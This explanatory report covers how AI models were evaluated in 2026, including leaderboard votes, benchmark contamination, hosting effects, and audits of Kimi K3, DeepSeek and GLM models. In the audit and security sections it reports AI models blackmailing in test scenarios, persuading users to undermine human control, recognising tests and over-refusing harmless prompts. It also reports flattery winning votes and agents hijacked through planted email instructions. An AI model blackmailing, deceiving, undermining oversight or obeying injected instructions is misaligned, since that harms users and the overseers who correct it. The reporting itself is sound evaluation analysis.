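People can still deliberately manipulate these leaderboards. Fleisig and colleagues showed on a public set of about 100,000 votes that skewed votes, prompts or submissions could move models many places in the ranking. They did not try this on the live site, and they expect the effort required to grow roughly in proportion to the number of votes.

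Kimi K3 ranked first in July 2026 on the Frontend Code leaderboard, where models build user interfaces. Its predecessor had ranked 18th. Notebookcheck's *Kimi K3 tops AI benchmark in a first for Chinese models* lists GPT-5.6 Sol in third place with 1,618 points. Based on the gap between their scores, K3 should beat GPT-5.6 Sol about 59% of the time.

K3 topped the ranking on the day Moonshot announced the model. Arena requires at least 1,000 votes before listing a model, so many of K3's votes probably came from anonymous testing. With 1,000 votes, the standard error is about 11 points, even if the opponents' ratings are exact. Choosing the highest-scoring of 27 equally good variants would then add about 22 points, less than half of K3's lead over Claude Fable 5, so the lead was probably real, at least for the pages that Arena's users asked for.

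The result was much weaker evidence about the model as a whole. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) used it to support its headline, along with K3's place above Claude Opus 4.8 on the text leaderboard. Moonshot was more cautious, saying that K3 still trailed the strongest closed models overall, according to TechRepublic's *Kimi K3 Beats Claude in Frontend Coding Test*.

### What votes reward and what they hide

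A vote records which of two answers someone preferred, usually after a short exchange. LMArena's operators said in a statement reported by The Decoder that it is a good thing if testing helps developers optimise for the preferences of millions of people. Preference is close to what a buyer wants to know about tone or the look of a web page, but it is a poor guide to honesty, because a confident false answer loses no votes if voters don't notice the error. Someone who shows a model a weak business plan may also prefer the answer that praises it, and their vote then raises the flattering model's score.

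A voter who wants an answer will probably vote against a model that refuses to give one, whether or not the refusal was justified. The rating therefore doesn't distinguish justified refusals from unjustified ones.

Rare faults barely affect a rating. Suppose a model does something so bad in 1% of its answers that it loses all of those votes. Against an otherwise equal opponent, its win rate falls from 50% to 49.5%, which lowers its rating by about 3.5 points. That is less than the margin of error on the leader's score in September. A pleasant habit that wins three extra votes in every hundred raises the rating by about 20 points.

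The prompts also leave some behaviours untested. Singh and colleagues noted that Arena's users were disproportionately developers, and that a sample of 33,000 conversations included dozens of questions about Star Trek but none that mentioned Chaucer. The site also limited prompts to 12,000 characters at the time, which kept out long documents. A model could lose track of a long manuscript or contradict itself over several days of work with little effect on its rating.

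Arena has begun to measure some behaviour without votes. In October 2026, it announced an Alignment Index in its *Product Changelog*. The index uses real sessions with AI agents to measure unauthorised actions, false attribution and deceptive completion. It does not cover flattery, tone or refusals in ordinary conversation.

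## Published benchmarks compared with hidden ones

Most benchmarks have an answer key or a program that checks the work, so a false answer can't score well just by sounding confident, as it can in a public vote. Developers fill their launch posts with benchmark scores, most of which are probably accurate. But even an accurate score can mislead readers about how a model will do on new work.

Published benchmarks can favour a developer's model partly because the developer chooses which ones to show. If the model beats a rival on half of all tests, the developer can publish only those results without saying anything false.

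Developers also train models towards the tests they expect to be judged by. A team that runs the same coding benchmark every week will keep the changes that raise the score and look for training data that resembles the test. The score can then rise faster than the model's ability at other kinds of coding, even if the model never trains on a test question.

A model's training data sometimes contains test questions or close variants of them, which is called contamination. Suppose a model can solve 60% of a certain kind of problem and has memorised the answers to a fifth of the test. It will get that fifth right, plus 60% of the rest, and score 68%.

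A hidden benchmark, whose tasks the tester keeps private, prevents most contamination. Keeping the tasks private is less effective at stopping developers from practising for the benchmark, because they can still train on similar tasks.

### Kimi K3's 35 benchmarks

Moonshot's launch table for Kimi K3 had 35 rows. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the newsletter writer scaling01 (2026) counted 30 rows where K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8, 19 where it beat GPT-5.6 Sol and 12 where it beat Claude Fable 5.

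If K3 and GPT-5.6 Sol were equally likely to win each of the 35 rows, K3 would win 19 or more, as it did, about 37% of the time. Against an equal opponent, K3 would win 30 or more, as it did against Opus 4.8, only about once in 90,000 tries. It would win 12 or fewer, as it did against Fable 5, about 4% of the time. So on these tests K3 was clearly better than Opus 4.8, about level with GPT-5.6 Sol and probably behind Fable 5. These odds are rough because the rows aren't independent. Twelve of them test vision, for instance, and a model that reads charts well will tend to win several of those together.

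Moonshot deserves credit for publishing the 23 rows on which K3 did not beat Fable 5, which was then first on the Artificial Analysis index, and the 16 on which it did not beat GPT-5.6 Sol. It could have published only the 12 rows on which K3 beat Fable 5. Every number would have been true, but a reader who didn't know about the other 23 rows might have calculated that an equal model would win all 12 only once in 4,096 tries.

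Moonshot still chose the 35 benchmarks. Besides the 12 vision tests, scaling01 counted 12 of agentic work (tasks a model carries out in several steps using tools), eight of coding and three of knowledge and reasoning. None tested long documents, cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, and none was a serious test of mathematics. In the first results from FrontierMath, a set of hard and mostly unpublished mathematics problems, K3 scored below GPT-5.2 Pro, a model seven months older. Nobody outside Moonshot knows whether it ran similar tests and left them out. On this evidence, scaling01 accepted that K3 was comparable to the best American models at coding, but not that it was better overall than GPT-5.6 Sol or Opus 4.8.

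### Testing models on questions they have not seen

If practice and leaked questions raise scores, models should do worse on tests they couldn't prepare for. In spring 2026, a group of analysts looked for this effect in 17 benchmarks, nine public and eight private. They divided each scale into steps, usually of five percentage points, and measured the time between the first closed model passing each step and the first open model doing so. For example, OpenAI's o1-preview came out on 12 September 2024, and DeepSeek's R1 passed several of the same steps on 20 January 2025, a lag of 4.3 months. The analysts made about 110 such measurements.

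Open models were 4 to 6 months behind on the public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months behind on the private ones. The results were basically the same for Chinese open models alone, at least from July 2024.

This is what one would expect if open-model developers prepared more for public tests, but the two groups of benchmarks also differ in other ways. All three benchmarks the analysts classed as "reasoning" were private, so open models may just be weaker at reasoning. Four of the nine public benchmarks relied largely on scores that developers or volunteers submitted, or that testers obtained under different conditions. OpenAI had some access to FrontierMath, which may have raised closed models' scores on a nominally private test. Some owners of private tests also avoid Chinese developers' own services and use other hosts, which sometimes run the models worse. The analysts raise most of these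 problems themselves. The lag is probably longer on private tests, but secrecy may explain only part of the difference.

An exam with new questions every year allows a closer comparison, because its style and difficulty stay roughly the same. Another analyst used Artificial Analysis's measurements to compare 19 models' scores on the 2024 and 2025 papers of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for strong school students. Humans did 4% better on the 2025 paper, but nearly all the models did worse. Kimi K2's score fell from 69.3% to 57.0%, a relative drop of about 18%. On average, the seven Chinese models lost 21% of their scores and the twelve Western models lost 10%.

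The p-value was 0.09, so if the two groups were really alike, a difference this large would occur by chance about one time in eleven. Scores from two other testers gave weaker results. Chinese models lost 19.4% and Western models 15.6% in one set, compared with 11.2% and 10.8% in the other. The analyst discounted both sets because they included many weak models, whose scores are noisy.

The main result also depends heavily on a few models. GPT-4o fell from 15% to 6%, a relative loss of 60%, and without it the Western average would be 6%. Alibaba's Qwen3 lost only 2%, about the same as OpenAI's o3. The seven Chinese entries came from four companies. They were all open-weight, while the Western models were all closed, so the comparison can't separate the effect of a developer's country from that of its release policy. A fall in score also doesn't prove contamination, because a model that never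 saw the old questions may still have been trained too narrowly. The result is suggestive for some Chinese models of 2025, but it is rather weak support for conclusions about Chinese models in general.

### The October 2026 revision of the Artificial Analysis index

In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave hidden tests more weight in its composite index "to prevent gaming". It also dropped GPQA Diamond, a public science test on which top models had little room left to improve. On 27 October, it launched version 5, in which tests that are private or have withheld answers make up 60% of the index. It reported that the gap between the best open and closed models had grown from 3 points to 12.

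Kimi K3.1 Pro was the open model in both comparisons. Four days earlier, Willison had noted that it scored 55, ahead of GPT-6 Astra at 53 and behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 58. In version 5, K3.1 Pro scored 46 and Astra scored 57, while Opus 5.5 stayed at 58.

Artificial Analysis changed the tasks at the same time as it increased the share of hidden tests, so the results don't show that K3.1 Pro had been doing well only on tests it had already been exposed to. The table shows the four tests that account for nearly all of the 12-point gap between K3.1 Pro and Opus 5.5. Its last column gives the difference in scores multiplied by the test's weight. K3.1 Pro's FrontierCode score comes from a report by the journalist 杨 (2026), *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线*.

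| Test | Hidden? | Weight | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 5.5 | Contribution to the gap, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench-Science | no | 15% | 34% | 59% | 3.8 |
| HLE-Diamond | no | 10% | 37% | 68% | 3.1 |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | yes | 15% | 25.5% | 46% | 3.1 |
| CritPt v2 (hard subset) | yes | 10% | 45% | 61% | 1.6 |

The two public tests contribute about 7 points and the two hidden ones just under 5. The differences on the other five tests, three of them hidden, must roughly cancel out. K3.1 Pro came first among all models on one of these five, the public coding test Terminal-Bench 4.0.

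Secrecy can't fully explain K3.1 Pro's results. HLE-Diamond is a refined selection from Humanity's Last Exam, an older public set of expert questions. If leaked questions had been raising K3.1 Pro's scores, it should have done relatively well there, yet it trailed by 31 percentage points. Terminal-Bench-Science is public but was new to the index, so developers may have had little time to practise on it. FrontierCode is hidden, but its standard is also unusually strict. The model must change real software in a way the project's maintainer would accept, and it scores zero if it fails any essential check.

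Removing easy questions also widens the gaps between models. CritPt v2 has 70 research-level physics problems, and the index leaves out 30 that seven leading models had solved in all five attempts. K3.1 Pro trailed GPT-6 Astra by 27 percentage points on the remaining 40. If both models could solve all 30 omitted problems, the gap on the full set would be about 15 points.

Open models have sometimes done well on hidden tests. In July, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 came second on AA-Briefcase, a fully private test of long office projects, with a rating of 1,543 against 1,574 for Fable 5. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 28% on FrontierCode, compared with 25.7% for Google's closed Gemini 4 Argon.

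Another problem with the 12-point figure, which Artificial Analysis disclosed, was that K3.1 Pro's weights weren't available yet. The best downloadable models, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM-5.3, both scored 32 points. That was 26 points behind Opus 5.5 and 4 behind Claude Haiku 5.5, one of Anthropic's cheaper models. The 12-point gap became a fair description of open-weight models on 4 November, when Moonshot AI released K3.1 Pro's weights. A month later, EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) put the gap at about 11 to 12 points.

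The old 3-point gap had the same problem. *Aufholjagd 🐉 Kimi K3.1 Pro rückt Claude Opus 5.5 auf die Pelle* (Schock, 2026) lists Kimi K3, whose weights were available, at 44 points on the index just before the revision. If only downloadable models count as open, the gap was therefore at most 14 points in the old version and 26 in the new one. The revision widened the gap whether or not K3.1 Pro counts as open.

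K3 had scored 57 in July. The 13-point drop doesn't reflect a change in the model, and K3.1 Pro's 55 in October was an improvement on K3, although it was lower than K3's July score. Even changing the model judges can move the scores. Artificial Analysis (2026) changed its judges in August while updating one of the tests, and scores rose slightly. Scores from different versions of the index aren't comparable, although news stories often compare them.

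The ranking of models is usually more stable than the gaps between them. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) used benchmark scores to estimate how fast AI prices were falling for a given quality. When Zhu left out benchmarks flagged for contamination, the ranking of models hardly changed (0.998, where 1 means no change), but the estimated yearly fall in prices changed by two-thirds.

### How many months behind?

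Stating the gap in months avoids having to interpret what a point on an index means, but it requires other choices, and published estimates for 2026 range from about one to ten months.

The research group Epoch AI uses its own composite, the Epoch Capabilities Index, which has no hand-picked weights. A statistical model looks at all the available scores and estimates a capability for each language model, along with a difficulty and a slope for each benchmark:

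expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope measures how sharply scores rise with capability. This method can compare models that have taken different tests, as long as the tests overlap enough.

Raschka used the Progress Index, which Artificial Analysis designed for comparisons over time. An online tracker, *How far behind is open-source AI?*, used an older version of the firm's main index, and scaling01 tried both that index and Epoch's.

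| Estimate | Scale | What it covers | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| scaling01 | Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | Kimi K3, July 2026 | 1.2 to 1.6 months |
| scaling01 | Epoch Capabilities Index (preliminary) | Kimi K3, July 2026 | 4.4 to 5.3 months |
| *How far behind is open-source AI?* | Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | leading open models, mid-2026 | 2 to 3.5 months |
| Epoch AI | Epoch Capabilities Index | average, January to May 2026 | 4 months |
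| Raschka | Artificial Analysis Progress Index | Kimi K3, when its weights came out | 95 days |
| Raschka | Artificial Analysis Progress Index | Kimi K3.1 Pro, when its weights came out | 64 days |

The first two rows cover the same model in the same month. In July, the Artificial Analysis index gave 58% of its weight to agentic work and coding, which were K3's strengths. The estimate on Epoch's scale included FrontierMath, where K3 was weak.

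The estimates also count from different days. Suppose a closed model comes out on 1 January, a better one on 1 March, and an open model matches the first on 1 May. Raschka counts from the day a closed model first reached that level, which gives four months. Epoch counts from the last day the best closed model was not clearly better than the open one, which gives two months.

The measured lag also depends on what counts as "clearly better". Epoch repeatedly resampled its benchmark scores and treated an open model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the samples. When Epoch instead required the open model's best estimate to be higher, the average lag rose from four months to six.

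The lag also depends on the date of measurement, because it grows every day until another open model comes out. K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot released its weights and 93 days behind on 3 December. Raschka's release-day figures leave out this growth, while Epoch's daily average includes it.

Epoch warns that its estimate may be too low, because open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks and closed labs don't always release their best models. Its average of four months is in line with the 4 to 6 months that the analysis of 17 benchmarks found on public tests. This agreement is weaker support than it seems, because that analysis took almost all of its data from Epoch.

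It is even harder to say whether the gap is closing. According to the online tracker, it peaked at almost 10 months with DeepSeek V3 in December 2024 and has since shrunk. In the analysis of 17 benchmarks, it was smallest around DeepSeek R1 in January 2025 and has since grown. These turning points are less than a month apart. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan et al., 2026) argues that measuring all models with one set of benchmarks is a mistake, because every benchmark is suited to a particular era. For example, a test that could distinguish between the models of 2024 may be too easy to distinguish between those of 2026.

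### What the index did with Kimi K3's guessing

All these estimates are about capability, but the Artificial Analysis index also includes one measure of behaviour, how often a model guesses on questions it can't answer correctly, which the firm calls the hallucination rate. Kimi K3's rate was 51%, up from 39% for Kimi K2.6, yet K3 scored 13 points higher on the index.

Both could happen because accuracy on these factual questions counted for 8% of the July index and avoiding hallucination for 4%, according to Artificial Analysis's published version history. K3's higher accuracy added about one point to its index score, while its higher hallucination rate took away only half a point. In September the firm raised the hallucination weight to 5%, so a model that always guesses still loses only five points compared with one that never guesses.

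The hallucination rate can be misleading because it is a share of only the questions a model did not get right, and K3 got more questions right. The figures Artificial Analysis published imply the following results per 100 questions.

| | Kimi K2.6 | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 33 | 46 |
| False answers | 26 | 28 |
| No answer | 41 | 26 |
| False answers as a share of all answers given | 44% | 37% |

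K3 gave only slightly more false answers than K2.6, and a smaller share of the answers it gave were false. But it was less likely to abstain when it couldn't answer correctly. Someone who checks every answer would probably prefer K3, while someone who relies on the model to abstain might prefer K2.6. The composite doesn't help them choose, and it doesn't measure flattery, tone or needless refusals.

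### Tests that outsiders cannot inspect

Outsiders can't check hidden tests, so a wrong answer key or an ambiguous question could lower a model's score for months without the developer or the public finding out.

Such errors do occur. In October, Artificial Analysis updated its factual test and revised ambiguous and erroneous questions, some of which it had presumably used to score K3 in July. It also removed questions that had become too easy. Together, these changes lowered models' scores by an average of 2 points, so the errors probably hadn't distorted the results much. In November, the firm regraded every model on CritPt v2 after the test's developers made the grading more robust.

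A tester can reduce the problem by publishing everything except the questions. Artificial Analysis publishes its prompts and grading rules and names its judges. For AA-Briefcase, it draws the judges from panels of three models made by different companies, which reduces the risk that a judge will favour models from its own family. It has also released a sample of its factual questions, chosen so that accuracy and hallucination rates match those on the private set.

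Anyone can run an open-weight model on the public sample of questions and compare the result with the published score. A large difference would suggest that something was wrong with the test or the set-up. If a later model did much better on the public questions than on the private ones, its developer may have trained on the public ones. People can't use the sample to find wrong answers in the private set, so they still have to trust the tester.

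Developers can see hidden questions when a model is tested through their own service. When Artificial Analysis first tested K3, the model was available only through Moonshot's service, so the private tasks passed through the company's computers. Moonshot would not have received the answer key, but it could have kept the questions. Once the weights are released, a tester with enough hardware can avoid this risk by running the model privately.

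## How the host and settings change what is tested

Most people who test a model as large as Kimi K3 use a host, which decides how to run the weights, what text to add to each prompt and which requests to block. Two testers who report on the same model may therefore have tested systems that behave differently.

### What a host can change

Hosts that store the weights at lower precision than the developer intended introduce small errors into the calculations. These errors can build up over a long answer, so low precision is a plausible cause when users say a model loses track halfway through a task. Moonshot explains in *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* that it checks hosts with long mathematics problems because short benchmarks can miss these errors. However, the advertised precision doesn't reliably predict accuracy. Artificial Analysis' *GLM-5.2 (Max) APIプロバイダーのベンチマークと分析* shows that DeepInfra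 reached only 73% of GLM-5.2's reference accuracy and Nebius reached 100%, although both labelled their services as four-bit.

The software that runs the weights also affects the answers. Masoudian, Elchafei and colleagues (2026), in *What We Observe as LLM Behavior Can Be a Side-effect*, ran three small models (1 to 1.5 billion parameters) in five common programs, with sampling switched off so that each model always chose its most probable next word. Scores for Google's Gemma barely changed. Scores for Meta's Llama-3.2-1B differed by an average of 0.055 on a 0-to-1 scale between Hugging Face's basic program and Ollama, a popular program for home computers. Llama's scores changed more on tests of social bias than on factual tests. Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026), in *The Silent Hyperparameter*, found that software can change benchmark scores for larger models too.

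A chat template turns a conversation into the single string of text that the model reads. When an engineer first ran Kimi K2 on the serving program vLLM, the template left out the marker that opens the model's turn, and the model often continued the conversation as plain text instead of replying. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* reports 218 valid tool calls (structured instructions to run a search or another program) in about 4,000 requests, compared with 1,286 on Moonshot's own service. After fixes to the template, the count rose to about 1,000 with the same weights. Someone testing the faulty version could have reported in good faith that K2 itself often fails to reply properly and can't use tools.

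Hosts can also add a system prompt, which may change a model's tone, the name it gives itself and the subjects it will discuss. A filter is a separate program that blocks requests or answers, and users can easily mistake a block for a refusal by the model. *"LLM Agent Performance" Is Not a Single Evaluation Target* (2026) notes that a rejection outside the model isn't direct evidence of the model's ability. It isn't direct evidence of the model's willingness either.

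Turning reasoning off removes the model's chance to check a first answer or reconsider a harmful one. A host that cuts answers short may also stop a model before it has finished reasoning. Hosts also differ in how much text they accept. For K3, Databricks accepted 205,000 tokens and most other hosts about a million, according to Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3 (Max) APIプロバイダーのベンチマークと分析*, so only some users could have tested K3 on a very long manuscript.

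Sampling settings affect how varied and consistent the answers are. For the same Llama model, Masoudian and colleagues list a default temperature of 0.6 in Hugging Face's software, 0.8 in Ollama and 1.0 in vLLM. By default, vLLM also stopped after 16 tokens, or about a dozen words. Some hosts apply a penalty that makes the model less likely to reuse words. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) reports that the developer's own service for an open Qwen model does this. Part of the style users attribute to Qwen may come from this penalty, which people running the downloaded weights may not use.

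### How accuracy varies between hosts

In August 2025, Artificial Analysis found that OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b scored differently on a mathematics exam depending on the host (Willison, *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers*, 2025). On 4 August 2026, Artificial Analysis launched the Endpoint Accuracy Index to measure such differences regularly (Artificial Analysis, 2026). An endpoint is one host's service for one model.

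The firm first runs the official weights on its own machines, using the developer's recommended settings, and publishes the details. It then gives this reference copy and each host the same three tests: 500 tool-calling tasks, 250 questions from Humanity's Last Exam and 25 questions about long documents. Each host's index is the average of its three scores, each expressed as a percentage of the reference score. Some hosts of gpt-oss-120b scored 22% on tool calling when the reference scored 37%. If such a host matched the reference on the other two tests, its index would be about 86%.

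Artificial Analysis' *Endpoint Accuracy Index v1.1 Methodology* requires 3 to 25 runs of each test. The firm treats a host as different from the reference only if the 95% confidence interval excludes 100%. The table shows the range for three models in autumn 2026. The middle row comes from Artificial Analysis' *gpt-oss-120b (High) API Provider Benchmarking & Analysis*.

| Model | Lowest host | Highest host |
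|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 73% (DeepInfra) | 100% (several) |
| gpt-oss-120b | 78% (Google Vertex) | 104% (Amazon Bedrock) |
| Kimi K3 | 93% (Databricks) | 102% (Parasail) |

A host that runs one model well may run another badly. Together AI reached 100% for Kimi K3 but only 81% for gpt-oss-120b. At launch, Artificial Analysis found that the lowest-scoring hosts of GLM-5.2 and gpt-oss-120b produced about half as many tokens as the reference, because of output limits or reduced reasoning. Many of the low scores therefore probably came from settings a host could change without altering the model's weights.

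The index covers accuracy only. A host could score 100% and still add a system prompt that makes the model flatter its users.

### Moonshot's checks of other hosts

Developers have a reason to check hosts, since users may blame the model for a host's mistakes. In 2025, Moonshot started sending a set of 4,000 requests to hosts of Kimi K2 and comparing the results with those from its own service. It checked whether each host's copy called a tool on the same requests as Moonshot's did, and whether the calls had the right format.

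In the November 2025 results of Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier*, Moonshot's service made 1,274 tool calls with the September version of K2, and Nebius's made 644. Chance can't explain this difference, because Moonshot's service averaged 84% on similarity when compared with itself, while Nebius's scored 51%. With the later K2 Thinking, Chutes made 3,657 calls and Moonshot made 1,958. Depending on the host, then, users could find that a Kimi model calls tools too rarely or much too often.

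Moonshot's service scored 100% for format, while Together's scored 72% on the September version. This comparison favours Moonshot, which sells the service it uses as the standard. According to vLLM, Moonshot's service includes a safeguard called the "Enforcer", which stops the model from calling tools that the user hasn't offered. On vLLM, which had no such safeguard, about a quarter of K2's calls failed the format check even after the template fixes, and some were for tools that the user hadn't offered. Moonshot's customers would not have seen this fault in the model. Artificial Analysis's reference copy is a better baseline for what the released weights do.

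Moonshot has since added tests of vision, long answers and coding. It also found that misused sampling settings explained a significant portion of the odd benchmark scores users had reported.

### Testing whether a host serves the released model

Someone who suspects that a host has altered a model can compare the host's answers with those from the released weights. Even identical copies usually give different answers when sampling is on, so Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) used a two-sample test in *Model Equality Testing*. They collected a batch of answers from each source and asked how often a difference as large as the one observed would occur if both batches came from the same model with the same settings.

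In the basic version of the test, they used 25 prompts, each asking the model to continue a snippet of Wikipedia, and collected about ten answers per prompt from each source. For every pair of answers to the same prompt, they counted the positions where both had the same character. They then calculated:

distance = average match within the reference answers + average match within the host's answers − 2 × average match between the two sets

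If the two sources are the same, answers match about as often between the sets as within them, and the distance is close to zero. Suppose the reference answers match one another at 20% of positions, the host's answers match one another at 30%, and the two sets match at 20%. The distance is then 0.2 + 0.3 − (2 × 0.2), or 0.1. A tester can check whether chance could produce such a distance by drawing many pairs of batches from the reference model alone and calculating the distance for each pair.

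In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 endpoints from nine hosts, covering four of Meta's Llama models. Each test cost less than a dollar. Eleven endpoints differed from the weights Meta had released, even though a match at either of two common precisions counted as a pass. All four of Perplexity's endpoints failed, and one was about as far from the real Llama as GPT-3.5 was. All the endpoints from Together, which Liang, one of the researchers, co-founded, passed. The paper discloses this connection and states that no host saw the results before publication.

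A failed test shows that the answers differ, but not that they are worse or that the host has cheated. On coding tasks, the distance was only moderately related to the difference in accuracy. The results are also more than two years old, so they are weak evidence of how these hosts run models today.

Later methods need fewer answers or allow more for honest differences. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) needs only one answer per prompt from the host. Mei and colleagues look for hosts that secretly send some requests to a cheaper model. They calculate how improbable each answer is under the model the host claims to run. A different temperature or penalty tends to shift these values for all the answers together, so the researchers correct for the overall shift and count the answers that still stand out.

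Mei and colleagues' method raised a false alarm at most 7% of the time on 26 ordinary endpoints for Qwen and Gemma models. With 200 requests and short answers, it had a 33% to 89% chance of catching a host that replaced 10% of answers with those of a closely related model. The older equality test never caught such a host when they adjusted it to accept the same range of honest settings. However, they were comparing their own method with one they had to adapt.

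Ten other endpoints were classed as special. Eight used four-bit weights, six ignored the temperature the user requested, and two added their own system prompt, with some overlap. A tester who asks for a temperature of zero can't assume the host will apply it.

### Kimi K3 under two configurations

The clearest evidence that configuration can affect qualitative behaviour comes from *Kimi K3 Safety Audit* (Agarwal, 2026), an Anzen Research report published two weeks after K3's weights. Agarwal tested K3 on Moonshot's own service with reasoning on and the company's filter active, and tested the official weights on Together with reasoning off and no filter.

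| Test | Moonshot: reasoning on, filter | Together: reasoning off, no filter |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful action in a blackmail scenario | 4% | 22% to 26% |
| Honesty score under pressure (0 to 1) | 0.94 | 0.508 |
| Refusal of harmless prompts | 70% | 4% |
| Refusal of unsafe prompts | 98% | 86.5% |
| Attempts to persuade users to undermine human control | 7% | 95% |

The range of 22% to 26% comes from scoring the same runs in two ways. Each configuration had 100 blackmail runs. The difference between 4% and 22% is 18 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 9 to 27. If the true rates were equal, a difference this large would occur only about once in 5,000 tries (Fisher's exact test), so chance is a poor explanation.

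The configuration also changed K3's rank against the models Agarwal tested for comparison. On honesty, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.85, GPT-4o 0.54 and DeepSeek V4 Pro 0.43, so K3 ranked first of four on Moonshot's service and third on Together.

The filter explains most of the difference in refusals of harmless prompts. The prompts came from XSTest and were written to sound dangerous, such as a question about how to kill a computer process. Moonshot's service returned empty answers to most of them. The 70% figure therefore reflects the filter much more than the model, and ordinary requests would presumably trigger the filter less often.

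The other differences are harder to explain, because the host, the filter and the reasoning setting all changed at once. Agarwal attributes the changes in honesty and blackmail to reasoning, which is plausible but can't be confirmed with this design. Poor hosting is an unlikely cause, since Moonshot and Together both later scored 100% on the Endpoint Accuracy Index for K3 with reasoning on. Running K3 on Together with reasoning on would have isolated the effect of reasoning.

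The audit is also the work of one person, and it used single exchanges without tools, whereas real agents act over many steps. Its appendix contradicts its main text. The appendix gives 22% to 26% as the spread between the two configurations, while the main text gives both figures for Together. If the appendix were right, the difference could be due to chance. But the main text repeats the 4% figure with a confidence interval, so the appendix is more likely to be wrong. For the refusal test, the appendix lists 44% for unsafe prompts and 98% for safe ones, which matches neither configuration. Agarwal published the logs, so others could check these figures.

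### Tests that the model recognised

In nearly every blackmail run, K3 stated that the situation was a test. Agarwal found such a statement in all 100 hand-coded transcripts, although model judges found fewer. On Together, the rate in the blackmail scenario was 91%. K3 used the phrase "agentic misalignment", the name of the research behind the scenario, in 42 of the hand-coded transcripts, and named Anthropic, which published the research, in 53.

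This evaluation awareness makes the blackmail figures hard to interpret. A model that recognises a test may behave better than usual, or worse because it treats the scenario as fiction with no victim. Neither 4% nor 22% is therefore a good estimate of how often K3 would blackmail someone in a situation it took to be real. Recognising the test did not reliably prevent harmful behaviour. If 91 of the 100 runs on Together included such a statement and 22 were harmful, at least 13 of the harmful runs included one.

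A second scenario, about leaking information, gives somewhat better evidence of how K3 ordinarily behaves. On Together, K3 called the scenario a test in only 36% of runs, and it never leaked anything. In the other 64 runs it did not mention a test, but a true leak rate of 4% or 5% could still produce no leaks in that many runs. With reasoning off, K3 may also have recognised the test without saying so.

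### When contradictory reports are both right

Suppose two people each send K3 five harmless prompts that sound dangerous, one through Moonshot's filtered service and the other through Together. At the rates in the audit, the first person has an 84% chance of getting at least three refusals, and the second has an 82% chance of getting none. If the first then posts that K3 refuses almost everything, and the second posts that it hardly ever refuses without reason, both are right about the system they used. More posts like these won't settle the disagreement unless they include the host, the settings and the date.

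Researchers often leave out such details too. Pape and colleagues examined more than 35,000 recent papers from machine-learning conferences and found that few named the serving software.

Different hosts can't explain every contradiction. Only Moonshot was serving K3 before 27 July, so the launch-week disagreements about how well it wrote must have had other causes, perhaps including some difference between Moonshot's app and its API.

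## What independent audits have covered

Agarwal's audit of Kimi K3 measured honesty, refusals and persuasion in the same model. Most independent studies of open models measure only one thing, usually hacking ability or willingness to write about politics. Government institutes do much of the testing for hacking ability, while volunteers, academics and free-speech organisations do most of the political testing.

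### Agreement with Chinese state positions

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, has measured how often Chinese models repeat the Chinese government's claims. In September 2025, CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones, including OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss, on 19 benchmarks. The DeepSeek models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Communist Party narratives as the American models. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports fairly low rates for both groups, with 5% in English and 12% in Chinese for DeepSeek V3.1, and 2% to 3% for the American models.

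In December 2025, CAISI published results for Kimi K2 Thinking from a larger set of questions. The score is the average percentage of party talking points that a model's answers agree with. K2 Thinking scored about 26% in Chinese, 7% in English and very low in Spanish and Arabic. A reviewer who tests the model only in English could therefore call it candid and miss the heavy censorship in its Chinese answers.

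A score of 26% means that the model's answers agreed with about a quarter of the talking points, not that a quarter of the answers were propaganda. A model would score 25% if every answer agreed with one talking point out of four. The scores also don't show that K2 Thinking was twice as compliant as DeepSeek V3.1, because CAISI had added both questions and talking points since the earlier report. The fair comparison is with DeepSeek R1-0528, which scored about the same on the expanded test in Chinese.

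CAISI calls the result censorship, but a model can also censor by leaving things out. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (Noels, Bied et al., 2025) distinguishes "hard" censorship, such as refusals and error messages, from "soft" censorship, where the model answers but omits or plays down key facts. Users notice a refusal immediately but will usually miss an omission unless they already know the subject.

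CAISI's 2026 assessments moved away from politics. Its report on DeepSeek V4 Pro covers capability and cost, its report on GLM-5.2 adds security and safeguards, and its reports on Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 are about hacking. So the 26% figure is a year old and describes a model that Moonshot has since replaced several times.

### Security results that changed within a year

An attacker can hijack an AI agent that reads someone's email by planting instructions that the agent then follows. In the September 2025 tests, agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely to follow such instructions as those built on leading American models. In a simulated workplace, hijacked agents sent phishing emails and gave away passwords.

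Ten months later, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 did much better. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), testers planted attacks in emails, calendar entries and documents, using the most effective of 31 public attacks for each combination of model and task. None hijacked GLM-5.2. Z.ai could have trained the model on public attacks, so a second test is more informative. In that test, software searched for new attacks tailored to each model, and GLM-5.2 held out for longer than the other open models but not as long as the closed American ones.

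The 2025 finding was true of DeepSeek's models at the time, but these results don't support a general claim that Chinese models are easy to hijack.

GLM-5.2's refusals depended on how a request was framed. CAISI sent it 30 single requests with a plainly malicious purpose, and it refused most of them. CAISI also gave it ten technical tasks that involved building working attacks on software but had no openly malicious purpose, and it never refused. It answered sensitive biology questions more often than American models did.

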